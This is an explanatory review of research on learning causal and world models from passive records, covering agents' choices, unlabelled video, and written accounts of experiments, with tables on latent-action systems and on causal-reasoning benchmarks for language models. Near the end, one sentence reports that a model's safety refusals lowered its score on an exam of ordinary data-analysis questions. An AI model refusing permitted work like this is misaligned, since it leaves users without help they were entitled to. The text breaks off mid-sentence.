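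Yu's result holds under idealised conditions. Both kinds of model must have the same information and demonstrations, be able to represent the true probabilities, and reach the best possible fit. The world-action model must also sample futures in proportion to their predicted probability, without favouring the most likely or the best. The copies match the demonstrator's results, as well as the frequencies of its actions, only if the demonstrator used no information beyond the history h. The highway drivers violate this last condition.

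Predicting futures can still be worthwhile when data is limited. A recorded future often shows which action led to it, so the action is easier to predict during training, and the part of the model that predicts futures can learn from large video collections. Better test results for such a model are therefore not evidence that it compares the consequences of different actions.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

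Inferring what an actor knows is harder than copying what it does, but under the right conditions an actor's choices reveal a great deal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Local interventions may alter that environment. Each one changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or flipping it. The agent knows what has changed but cannot practise in the altered environment.

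Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays small under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility. When the regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to it. If the agent has no regret, its choices determine the causal graph and its probabilities exactly. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions.

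Exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but never its average, in which case it would have no effect on the agent's choices. The theorem also excludes tasks in which one decision is always best, since an agent can succeed at those without knowing anything about the environment.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor has two drugs. Drug A cures ordinary infections, drug B cures resistant ones, and neither has any other effect. An earlier course of antibiotics may make resistance more likely. The doctor can't test for resistance, tries to cure as many patients as possible, and knows the true probabilities. An observer sees only the prescriptions and wants to know the chance p that a patient given the earlier antibiotics has a resistant infection.

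1. The observer tells the doctor that everyone on a ward was given the earlier antibiotics. The doctor prescribes B, so p must be at least 0.5.
2. The observer then describes wards where only a fraction q of the patients were given the antibiotics, and the rest have infections that somebody has made ordinary. The doctor can't tell the patients apart, so each has a resistant infection with probability q × p.
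3. As q rises from 0 to 1, the doctor prescribes A at first and switches to B at q = 0.625.
4. At the switching point the two drugs cure equally many patients, so q × p = 1 − q × p. This gives p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

The observer repeats the procedure for patients who were given no earlier antibiotics. The doctor prescribes A for them, so this time the observer mixes in patients whose infections have been made resistant. The doctor switches at q = 0.714, so the chance of resistance without earlier antibiotics is 1 − 1/(2 × 0.714) = 0.3. The observer now knows that earlier antibiotics raise the chance of resistance from 30% to 80%, without having seen any test results or recoveries. For larger graphs, the proof uses switching points in the same way to recover every arrow and every probability.

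If the doctor is slightly careless, the observer can estimate p only within a range. For example, if the doctor's choices sometimes cure up to 5 fewer patients per 100 than the best choice would, the first switch could come anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer would put p between 0.76 and 0.84.

The theorem proves less than the word "learn" in the paper's title might suggest. The doctor's prescriptions contain the same information as a causal model, but Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the theorem doesn't establish how the agent represents that model, or whether it does so at all. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. If the records don't determine the causal graph, no learner can become robust to every shift from those records alone.

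Richens and Everitt illustrate this with a classifier that predicts a label from features the label causes, such as a disease from its symptoms. Records of the two together don't show which causes which, so they aren't enough to determine how the classifier should adjust when somebody intervenes on the symptoms. Unlabelled data could help if they come from a population where somebody has changed how common the disease is. If the symptoms change too, the disease must influence them.

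### What the observer needs to know and control

To calculate p, the observer used the doctor's utility, which was known in advance, and the doctor's choices across a finely graded series of mixtures. The doctor also had to believe the descriptions. An observer who picks the mixtures and learns from the responses is experimenting on the doctor, and so isn't a passive learner. A passive learner could do the same calculation only if someone else had asked the questions and recorded the answers. Collecting such records might be cheaper than running a clinical trial, because nobody has to infect patients if the doctor answers hypothetical questions sincerely.

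The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables its utility depends on, which is true of most diagnosis and prediction but not of driving. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks like driving, and *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and Abel, covers agents whose actions change their surroundings. According to Levine's summary, if an agent can pursue a wide enough range of many-step goals, one can work out from its policy how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The error in these probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals that chain n smaller goals together. Again, the observer has to see how the agent responds to a very wide range of goals.

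### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Ordinary records usually show an agent in only one or a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict from such records about what the agent will do in a new environment. They generously assume that the observer knows which outcome the agent tries to maximise and how each of the agent's decisions turns out in the familiar environment, and that it can take the agent's beliefs about those results to be correct.

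Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. A variable Z, based on blood pressure, is 1 in some patients and 0 in others. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 in everybody. There are five equally common types of patient, and the system might have either of two models of how they would respond:

| Type | Z without the second drug | Recovers on 0 / on 1 | With the second drug, first model | With the second drug, second model |
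|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Recovery rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit everything that has happened so far, and a system with either one prescribes treatment 1 to current patients. Once the patients take the second drug, a system with the first model keeps prescribing treatment 1, while a system with the second switches to treatment 0. The observer cannot predict whether the system will switch.

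The observer can still calculate a range for the system's estimate of treatment 1's advantage. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, and treatment 1's extra recoveries among them equal 20% of all patients. The observer doesn't know how the other 60% would respond, and they could shift the advantage by up to 60 points either way, so the estimate must lie between −40 and +80 points. If 80% of patients already had Z = 1, with the same recovery rates among them, the known advantage would be 40 points and the unknown part at most 20 points either way. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0.

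Weaker assumptions give wider ranges for the original example:

| What the observer assumes | Advantage of treatment 1 in the system's model, in points |
|---|---|
| The system's beliefs about current patients are exact and its goal is recovery | −40 to +80 |
| The beliefs may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −55 to +88 |
| The goal is a proxy, met in at least 90% of recoveries | −64 to +82 |
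| The goal may have nothing to do with recovery | −100 to +100 |

Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer also cannot rule out any decision, however long its record of past behaviour, if it knows that the mechanism behind Z will change but not how. Records of the system in several environments with different interventions narrow the range of possible decisions. With enough of these records, the observer approaches the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem.

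Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the familiar environment. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour can never show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or that it believes they are close to fair. Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to infer. The system's estimate of how often treatment 1 prevents a recovery that treatment 0 would have brought about among current patients could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

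### Goals and beliefs

An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal may also be unable to infer its beliefs, because agents with different goals and different beliefs can make the same choices. If the doctor who switched drugs at q = 0.625 valued every cure equally, the doctor believed that 80% of patients given antibiotics had resistant infections. If the doctor valued curing a resistant infection twice as much as curing any other, the switch would come when 2 × q × p = 1 − q × p, so switching at q = 0.625 would imply a belief of only 53%.

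The observer could tell these two doctors apart by asking more questions, about wards where somebody has set whether each patient's infection is resistant, so that the doctor's beliefs about antibiotics don't matter. A doctor who values all cures equally switches to B when half the infections are resistant, while one who values curing a resistant infection twice as much switches when a third are.

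That works only because the observer assumes that the doctor wants cures and knows what the drugs do. Imagine another doctor who wants patients to stay ill but has the drugs mixed up, believing that A cures resistant infections and B cures ordinary ones. For a ward of mostly resistant infections, this doctor picks B expecting it to fail, while the well-meaning doctor picks B expecting it to work. The two write the same prescriptions for every mixture of infections that the observer can describe. In Levine's words, "the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal", so the observer needs further assumptions to choose between them.

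The difference matters when the doctors' beliefs change. If both read an accurate leaflet about the drugs and believe it, the well-meaning doctor keeps prescribing as before, and the other starts to prescribe the wrong drug on purpose. A learner with records from before and after the leaflet could tell them apart if it knew what the doctors had read and that they believed it.

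## Learning from video in which the actions are not recorded

Most video has no record of the actions taken, whereas the observer who studied the doctors had their prescriptions. It shows a door opening or a cup moving across a table, but not which key the player pressed or how hard the hand gripped. Such video is far more plentiful than logs that include every action, so researchers have looked for ways to learn the effects of actions from it.

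### Predicting without an action input

The simplest approach is to train a model to predict the next frame from the earlier ones. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that such a model implicitly averages over the behaviour in its data. If h is the video so far and a is the unrecorded action, the model learns

P(next frame | h) = Σ P(a | h) × P(next frame | h, a), summed over the actions a

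The first factor describes the actor's habits, and the second describes what follows each action. The video determines only the total.

Suppose players of a computer game press a key to open a door. The key sometimes fails, and a failed attempt leaves no trace on the screen. The door never opens by itself, and it opens in 72% of recordings. Players might press the key in 80% of recordings and succeed in 90% of those, or press it in 90% and succeed in 80% of those. The chance that a press opens the door could be anything from 72% to 100%, and more such recordings would not narrow the range. A model trained on them correctly predicts that the door will open 72% of the time, but a player can't work out from that prediction how likely a press is to open the door.

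A hundred recordings that included the key presses would nearly settle it, because they would show about 80 presses and 72 openings. The unlabelled video can teach a model what the door looks like and what lies behind it, so the labelled recordings only have to show how pressing the key relates to the door opening.

### Inferring a code for each change

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, introduced LAPO, a method that infers the missing actions from the video itself. It assigns each change between frames a latent action, which is a code that stands in for an action nobody recorded. The method has five steps:

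1. An inverse model receives the frames before and after a change and outputs a code, which is a short list of numbers.
2. The method rounds the code to the nearest entries in a limited codebook.
3. A forward model receives the earlier frames and the rounded code, and predicts the later frame. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error of this prediction.
4. The inverse model assigns a code to every step of the video, and a policy learns to predict the code from what was on the screen beforehand. This is behaviour cloning with codes in place of actions.
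5. A decoder learns which real action goes with each code, using a small set of recordings that include the actions.

Without the second step, the inverse model could pass the whole later frame to the forward model, which would only have to copy it. A limited code has room only for what the forward model can't predict from the earlier frames. If nothing else in the game is random, the shortest description of that information is the button the player pressed.

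Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on 16 video games, using recordings of an expert program. In many of the games, the codes formed clusters that matched the real actions, even though training used no action labels. With fewer than 256 labelled steps for the decoder, the policy reached about 44% of the expert's score, which matched a program that had learned from scratch over 4 million steps of play. In another version, the learner was no longer passive, because the policy went on to play the games and learn from its rewards. It reached the expert's level within 4 million steps.

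*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea on a much larger scale. The model trained on 30,000 hours of internet video of platform games, with only eight possible codes per frame. A person can give Genie a picture and play inside it by choosing a code at each step. Nobody knows in advance what the codes do, but each keeps its meaning from one picture to the next, so a player can learn them like the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. Bruce and colleagues also used Genie's inverse model to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a game that Genie had almost certainly never seen. They trained a policy to predict these labels and used 200 samples of the expert's real actions to translate the codes into game actions. The policy scored as well as one trained on the expert's real actions throughout.

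A code describes what happened, which may differ from what the actor did. For the sticking door, the inverse model would need one code for "the door opens" and another for "nothing happens", so a failed press would get the same code as no press. A policy that copied these codes would press the key 72% of the time instead of 80%. A planner that chose the code for an opening door would make a worse mistake, because the forward model would predict certain success although the key works only 90% of the time. Schmidt and Jiang acknowledge that the codes capture visible effects. They suspect that in games with a scrolling screen, the codes also have to describe newly revealed scenery, which no button controls.

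Most of these systems copy the actor, but *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) searches the latent action codes for a policy better than the actor's, and uses the few available action labels only to translate that policy into real actions. The search has to avoid choosing codes that reflect only good luck.

### When the code follows the wrong movement

In a simple game, most changes on the screen are the player's doing. In ordinary video, the camera shakes and other people walk past. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified version of the method in which every model is linear. The next observation is

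o′ = o + q + e

where o is the current observation, q is the change that the actor causes and e is every other change. Suppose that neither q nor e is correlated with o. The forward model can then copy o, and all it needs from the code is information about q + e. If the code has room for d numbers, the smallest error comes from recording the d directions in which q + e varies most, as in the statistical method called principal component analysis. The error that remains is the total variance in the other directions.

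This calculation does not depend on who caused the change. Suppose a hand moves with a standard deviation of 1, a passer-by moves with a standard deviation of 2, and the code is a single number. A code for the hand leaves an error of 4, the variance of the passer-by's movement, while a code for the passer-by leaves an error of 1, so training selects the code for the passer-by. If the passer-by's standard deviation were 0.5, a code for the hand would leave an error of 0.25, and training would select that code instead.

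Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the actor and the other agents each produced eight independent kinds of movement. When the others' movements were half as large as the actor's, an eight-number code captured the actor's actions. When the others' movements were twice as large, the code captured them first, and changing the code's size could not exclude them. Random sensor noise did much less harm because it spreads evenly over all 128 numbers in the observation.

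Skilled actors cause a different problem. If every player jumps on reaching a gap, the forward model can predict the jump from the gap alone, so the code doesn't need to encode it. In the simulations, the more predictable an actor's choices were from the observation, the less information the code contained about them. A person playing inside such a model might find no code for stopping at the edge, much as the driving model stops at every red light whatever action it receives. Zhang and colleagues recommend video of actors who behave more randomly, which would bring the recordings closer to a series of experiments.

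Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, tested neural networks on videos of four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid. They put moving video in the background, shook the camera and changed the body's colour. Under these conditions, policies built on LAPO's codes did worse than policies that simply cloned the few labelled recordings. The team then redesigned the method, which made the real action about eight times easier to recover from the code, by their measure, and roughly doubled the policies' scores. The redesigned policies were still only slightly better than cloning.

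One of their changes was to enlarge the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. When the background moves a lot, a small code may have room only for the background. The larger code contains the action, along with a great deal else that a limited code is meant to exclude.

Using the labels earlier helped much more. LAPO uses them only to train the decoder, after the codes are fixed. Nikulin and colleagues also trained the codes to predict the real action wherever a label was available. With labels for about 2.5% of the recordings, this raised scores roughly fourfold, to 44% of what a clone achieved with every action labelled. In Zhang and colleagues' linear simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to correct the codes, even when the others' movements were large. *LAFP* (2026) cites several studies in which labels for around 10% of the data significantly improved imitation. The share needed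 evidently depends on how much else is moving, so none of these percentages applies generally.

Nikulin and colleagues got their least encouraging result when they tested transfer between bodies. They learned codes from videos of three of the bodies and used labelled recordings of the fourth. The resulting policy was no better than one that cloned the labelled recordings without any video. A robot that learns from videos of people has to make a similar and probably harder transfer.

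The method also has theoretical support. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that LAPO's training objective, with an added term for the entropy of the codes, identifies suitable representations of the actions under certain conditions. But real video may not meet such conditions. For example, the formal model in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) assumes that, given the part of the world the actor controls, the action doesn't depend on anything else that varies. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian violates this assumption, because the braking depends on the pedestrian, whom the driver doesn't control.

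Recent systems differ over which changes should count as actions. *OnlyAct* (2026) counts any change caused by the agent or the camera. This suits a first-person game, where turning the camera is one of the player's actions, better than a video of a cook filmed by someone else. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), a project at Meta, trained on varied everyday video and found that continuous codes with limited capacity could capture its complexity, but codes from a fixed list could not. One code captured a person entering the room, and the researchers could transfer that event to another video. Because the videos did not all show the same kind of body, most of the codes described changes at a particular place in the camera's view. A separately trained controller translated known actions into these codes, and planning with the codes worked about as well as planning with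 models trained on real actions.

### Who supplied the labelled actions

Two systems are often cited as evidence that a little labelled data is enough. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta that plans the movements of robot arms. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that plays Minecraft. The table compares their data with that for LAPO and Genie.

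| System | Video without actions | Recordings with actions | Who acted in the labelled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO, without further play | About 8 million frames | Fewer than 256 steps | An expert program |
| Genie, on CoinRun | 30,000 hours | 200 samples | An expert at the game |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours | Under 62 hours | People steering a robot arm |
| Dreamer 4, diamond test | None | 2,541 hours | Paid players |
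| Dreamer 4, tests with fewer labels | 2,531 or 2,441 hours | 10 or 100 hours | Paid players |

None of these learners chose an action and then learned from its result in the real environment. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 did act after training, when they were tested.

V-JEPA 2 was trained in two stages, without latent actions. It first learned to fill in hidden parts of videos by predicting a compressed description of what was missing instead of the pixels. Assran and colleagues then froze this part of the model and used 62 hours of robot videos to train a second part to predict how the description changes when a robot arm moves. The recordings included the gripper's position in every frame, and the researchers computed each action from the change in position. Everything the model learned about the effects of the arm's commands therefore came from these recordings. The researchers call the robot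 videos unlabelled because they ignored any information about the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded.

To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the goal. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result resembles the picture, carries out the first one and plans again. Assran and colleagues tested the model in two labs that had contributed no training data, with 20 trials for each kind of task. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, which clones actions, succeeded in 15% and 10%, although it had trained on far more robot data. The difference may be due to planning as well as to the million hours of video. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video and then on the same collection of robot recordings, never succeeded at either task. Its planner could consider only a tenth as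 many candidate actions at each step because the model was so slow.

For these tasks, people also had to give V-JEPA 2's planner pictures of two intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup. The model had to infer the direction of the arm's movements from the image, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

Dreamer 4 is best known as the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without practising in the game, but all 2,541 hours of the video it learned from were labelled with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It learned a world model from these recordings and then practised inside the model. In the real game, it found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine them, in 29%. An agent built on a pretrained vision-language model and trained to imitate the players made the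 pickaxe in 11%.

Hafner and colleagues took two precautions to keep the world model from confusing a player's aims with the effects of the player's actions. They did not let its predictions depend on the task, and they trained those predictions on randomly chosen stretches of play instead of stretches that ended in success. Otherwise the model could have learned that digging is sure to uncover diamonds when the player is looking for them.

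They tested smaller amounts of labelled data separately. Where the actions were missing, the model received a fixed placeholder, so it had to predict the whole range of things players might do next. Where it had the action, it could narrow the range. Hafner and colleagues scored the predicted frames on a scale from 0% (a model trained with no actions) to 100% (a model trained with all of them):

| Labelled recordings | Similarity of pixels | Similarity of image structure |
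|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only Minecraft's ordinary world, tested in its two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

The last row is the most surprising, since the two other worlds look quite different and the model was trained on them only through unlabelled video. This suggests that a model can learn what the keys do in one world, learn separately what another world looks like, and combine the two. But these scores measure how well the model reproduces recordings of people playing as they normally do. Hafner and colleagues did not report an agent that learned to find diamonds with only 10 or 100 hours of labelled play.

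A harder test is to let a person play inside the model and do things that the original players might not have done. In the version of Dreamer 4 trained with all the actions recorded, a person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a small wall. In Oasis, an earlier model, the player completed five. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures the player had not built. Oasis takes actions as input, but it appears to have predicted what players usually do next instead of the effects of the player's key presses.

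### Simulator logs and human video

Action labels solve only part of the problem, because the actor's reasons may also be missing. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts fully logged simulators with human video. If the records have coverage and exchangeability (no hidden reasons behind the actions), what follows a recorded action is also what would follow if someone imposed it. A simulator can provide exchangeability by logging every input to its control program. Yu and colleagues think that many tabletop robots also come close to exchangeability.

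A model that learns from videos of people has to infer their actions, and the videos also leave out much of what the people knew. Suppose 30% of the pans in a collection of cooking videos are hot. The cooks can feel the heat as they reach out, so they use a cloth for the hot pans and lift the others with bare hands. Nobody in the videos who lifts a pan bare-handed gets burnt. A learner that estimated the risk of a bare-handed lift from these videos alone would put it at zero, but somebody who lifted every pan that way would get burnt 30% of the time. Perfect labels for every hand movement would not correct the mistake, because the videos don't show which pans were hot.

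Yu and colleagues add that experiments don't fully solve the problem if a model still has to infer the actions from video. Even if researchers restore a scene to its starting state and try different actions, a wrong prediction might come from either the world model or the model that inferred the action. Yu and colleagues therefore reserve the strongest claims about the effects of actions for tests in which somebody controls the action directly.

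The Minecraft recordings fall between a simulator's log and human video. They contain the players' actions and what was on the screen, but Dreamer 4 can look back only 9.6 seconds. A player who saw lava behind a wall a minute ago will dig somewhere else, so the model may underestimate the danger of digging through walls. A longer memory could correct that error, because the lava is in the recording. The cooking videos don't show how hot the pans are, so the learner would need another source, such as a thermal camera or a cook who mentions that the pan is hot.

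## Learning from written accounts of experiments

Written accounts often include the reason for an action, which a video leaves out. For example, a cook might mention that a pan is hot. A trial report describes who got the drug, how the investigators assigned it, what happened to the patients and what the investigators concluded. A language model trained on such reports learns passively, but much of the text describes interventions.

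A model could learn several things from written accounts of experiments, and they are easy to confuse. It might learn a reported finding, such as that dexamethasone reduces deaths among patients on ventilators. It might learn to infer an unfamiliar drug's effect from trial results. It might also learn how to test a drug that nobody has tried, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether each patient receives it. A model can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

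### Learning how to experiment

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could become a scientist by reading a textbook of other people's experiments. In a test with five variables, they trained a network to imitate records of an expert's experiments. The records covered 1,277 graph structures, with new effect strengths in every episode. In each episode, the expert set every variable in turn to 4 or −4, then chose how to raise the target. The trained network earned close to the maximum reward even when it had to find and use a link from D to E that never appeared in the records.

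The method can work because the expert runs the same experiments whatever the results, so the network can repeat them in an unfamiliar system without knowing anything about it and keep the results in memory. If setting D to 4 raises E by 6, and no other intervention changes E by more than 2, the network only has to pick the largest effect, as the expert did in other systems. The test was still demanding because each variable had its own input and pair of actions, so the network couldn't treat D as interchangeable with A or B, and no record had shown that acting on D could raise E.

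A cruder rule, such as repeating whichever intervention had left the target highest, could also have earned some reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of two such rules and two rules based on correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched those of any of the four rules.

Variety in the training records mattered a great deal. When the researchers cut the number of training structures from 1,277 to 428, the network handled new links less well. With 195, it did poorly and got worse as training went on. But when trained on linear systems and tested on nonlinear ones, it earned over 75% of the best possible reward.

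The network also needed interventional data about each new system. Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested two versions that couldn't experiment. One went straight to the target, and the other first watched the system vary by itself. Watching helped a little, but both versions earned far less reward than the one that intervened.

Neither version received a report of somebody else's experiments on the new system. Such a report would have contained the same information as the network's own experiments, because the expert always intervened on every variable regardless of the results. Lansdell's watching network learned from disturbances it had not chosen, which suggests that learning from such a report could work. The result therefore shows that a new system requires new experiments, but not that the learner has to carry them out.

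A variant with ten variables tested whether the network could adapt its experiments. Only five variables mattered in each episode, a cue marked which ones, and the expert intervened only on those. The network learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen the expert test, and then used the results to reach the target. Because of the cue, it did not have to work out which variables were worth testing, which is often the hard part for a scientist.

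### What an explanation adds

Lampinen and colleagues' next task took place in a simulated room, which the network saw as images. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, but only one of these properties was relevant in each episode. The network earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that property. In the first three trials, it had a wand that could change an object's features. For example, the network could turn one of several identical squares into a circle and pick it up, and a reward would mean that shape was the relevant property. In the last trial, it had no wand and had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different way.

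During training, the network also learned to predict a sentence explaining the result of each experiment, for example that shape was the correct property and this object was the only square. Networks trained on the same expert's behavior without the explanations learned the task much less well.

In another test, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the records were not enough to determine which property mattered. Lampinen and colleagues call these data perfectly confounded, in the sense that the three properties always occur together, not that a hidden variable influenced the choice. They trained some networks to predict explanations about shape and others to predict explanations about texture. When the researchers later separated the properties, each network chose objects by the property in its explanations.

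The explanations resolved the ambiguity because whoever wrote them knew the answer. Networks with the same images and rewards behaved differently depending on the explanations they received. This dependence is a risk, because a network given mistaken explanations would presumably have followed them too.

An explanation can help more safely by supplying a missing variable. On the ward where the drug helped but looked harmful, notes that explained each treatment decision by the severity of the illness would let a reader adjust for severity. If the notes recorded only the doctor's opinion that the drug works, the reader would have to trust the doctor's judgement.

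In their last experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. They described the wand game in text and put four complete example games in the prompt. Only two of the three properties ever counted in the examples, and the third counted in the test game. Chinchilla chose each experiment from a list of options, read the result and then made a final choice. It succeeded with the new property when the examples included explanations and reasoning, but not when they contained only the actions and results.

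The success depended on well-chosen examples. For each condition, the researchers tried ten prompts on games with the two familiar properties and kept the best. The expert in those prompts always tested colour, then shape, then texture. In another version, the expert stopped testing once it had found the right property, and Chinchilla did much worse when texture was the new property. The examples in that version included no tests of texture and never more than one failed experiment. A model may therefore need to read about failed experiments as well as successful ones to learn to keep testing after a failure.

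### Recalling causes that somebody wrote down

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models "cannot be causal". In their example, a scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and use a statistical method to infer that altitude affects temperature, while a language model can get the same conclusion from an encyclopedia article. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when models answer causal questions correctly, it is because their training text contained the relevant causal facts. The models would also learn false statements this way, which would explain why they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

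The causal hierarchy theorem proves that observations without causal assumptions leave questions about interventions open. Zečević and colleagues acknowledge a "loop hole" for language models. A model observes the sentence "higher places are colder because of their altitude" as a string of words in a text, but the sentence also states a causal assumption of the kind the theorem requires. Because the variables in a model of text can be causal facts about things outside the text, learning which sentences occur can also mean learning what causes what.

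Zečević and colleagues doubt that this counts as understanding, which they associate with learning from the measurements themselves. By that standard, neither the doctor in Lima nor anyone else who learned about dexamethasone from a journal understands what it does. They can still predict the effect of giving the drug if the report is right. The objection is stronger when nobody has written the answer down. Lampinen and colleagues' network handled a link that was absent from its records, but only by experimenting.

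### Inferring causes from reported data

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used letters for the variables so that models could not answer from recall. Its benchmark, Corr2Cause, has more than 200,000 items on systems of two to six variables. Each item lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then makes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the list (the Markov equivalence class).

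For example, if the list fits both the chain A→B→C and the fork A←B→C, the claim that A directly causes B is invalid. If the list fits only the collider A→C←B, the claim that A directly causes C is valid.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 language models, and all performed close to random. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that some older models often called every claim invalid. More than 80% of the claims are invalid, so a model that did this would be right more than 80% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the F1 score, which combines the share of the valid claims that a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. Training on the benchmark raised the scores, but the models learned little that transferred. One model's F1 fell from 95 to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the questions, and another's fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables.

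Later researchers got much better results by having models follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding a causal graph:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, whether alone or given some of the others.
2. Look for two unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If that neighbour was not among the variables that made them independent, draw arrows from both into it.
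3. Draw any further arrows whose direction follows from those already drawn.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that remains.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, turned these steps into a series of questions. All five of the models they tested improved, and the results held up when they renamed the variables or paraphrased the text. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tried the approach on models that reason at length before they answer:

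| Model | How the researchers asked | F1 on Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 20 |
| GPT-4 | Original benchmark prompt | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One prompt with all four steps | 65 |
| o3-mini | One prompt with all four steps | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | A separate prompt for each step | 80 |
| o3-mini | A separate prompt for each step | 84 |

GPT-4 was not given the four steps, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better instructions. It does show that a language model can infer more from a list of correlations than the near-random scores of 2023 suggested.

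High scores can also mislead. CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, consists of yes-or-no questions that give a causal graph and some probabilities in words. Recent models regularly score over 90% on it. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that many of CLadder's questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the question. In the ward's records, where recovery rates were 74% without the drug and 54% with it, the same comparison would suggest that the drug does harm.

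Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from the questions. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A sensible reader without the graph might also guess by comparing the two probabilities. But when the researchers deleted the probabilities too, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A random forest, a simple statistical model that does no causal reasoning, scored 87% on CLadder after training on surface features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues think the language models learned similar patterns from copies of the benchmark on the internet.

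They also tested leading models on CounterBench, a newer set of questions about what would have happened otherwise, and all scored close to 50%. The random forest scored 79% on it without further training. CounterBench evidently has shallow patterns of its own, so a poor score on it is hard to interpret too.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a more informative test because it gives models new problems and lets them decline to answer. It generates a causal graph, a story that describes the graph and a table of data, which the model writes code to analyse. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil drainage affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it. The subsidy is an instrument, like the ward's drug shortages, so irrigation's average effect on erosion over all farms is not identifiable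 without further assumptions.

All twelve models in the test recovered the graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in how accurately they determined what the data would support. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer, or rightly declined to give one, in 96% of cases on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% on a harder exam. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 69% and 85%, with some safety refusals counting against it on the first exam. The most common reasoning error was treating an effect as identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. Some models were right about nearly every identifiable effect but declined to answer only about half of the questions that had no answer.

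These results show that current models can do much more than recite known causes. They can read an invented story, extract its causal structure and often work out an effect that no text contains. They still make errors, and even on effects they estimated well, they often gave margins of error that were too narrow.

### When observations and experiments disagree

Real documents often mix the two kinds of evidence. A review article might describe both hospital records in which treated patients did badly and a trial in which the treatment helped. A reader who wants to know the treatment's effect should give priority to the trial.

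Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested whether small language models can learn to do this. Xun generated artificial worlds in which raising X raises Y, but a hidden confounder makes high values of X occur with low values of Y. The models read a few records from a world and predicted Y for several imposed values of X. Xun trained models of the same design on different kinds of records and tested each on the kind it had trained with, in the same 50 worlds:

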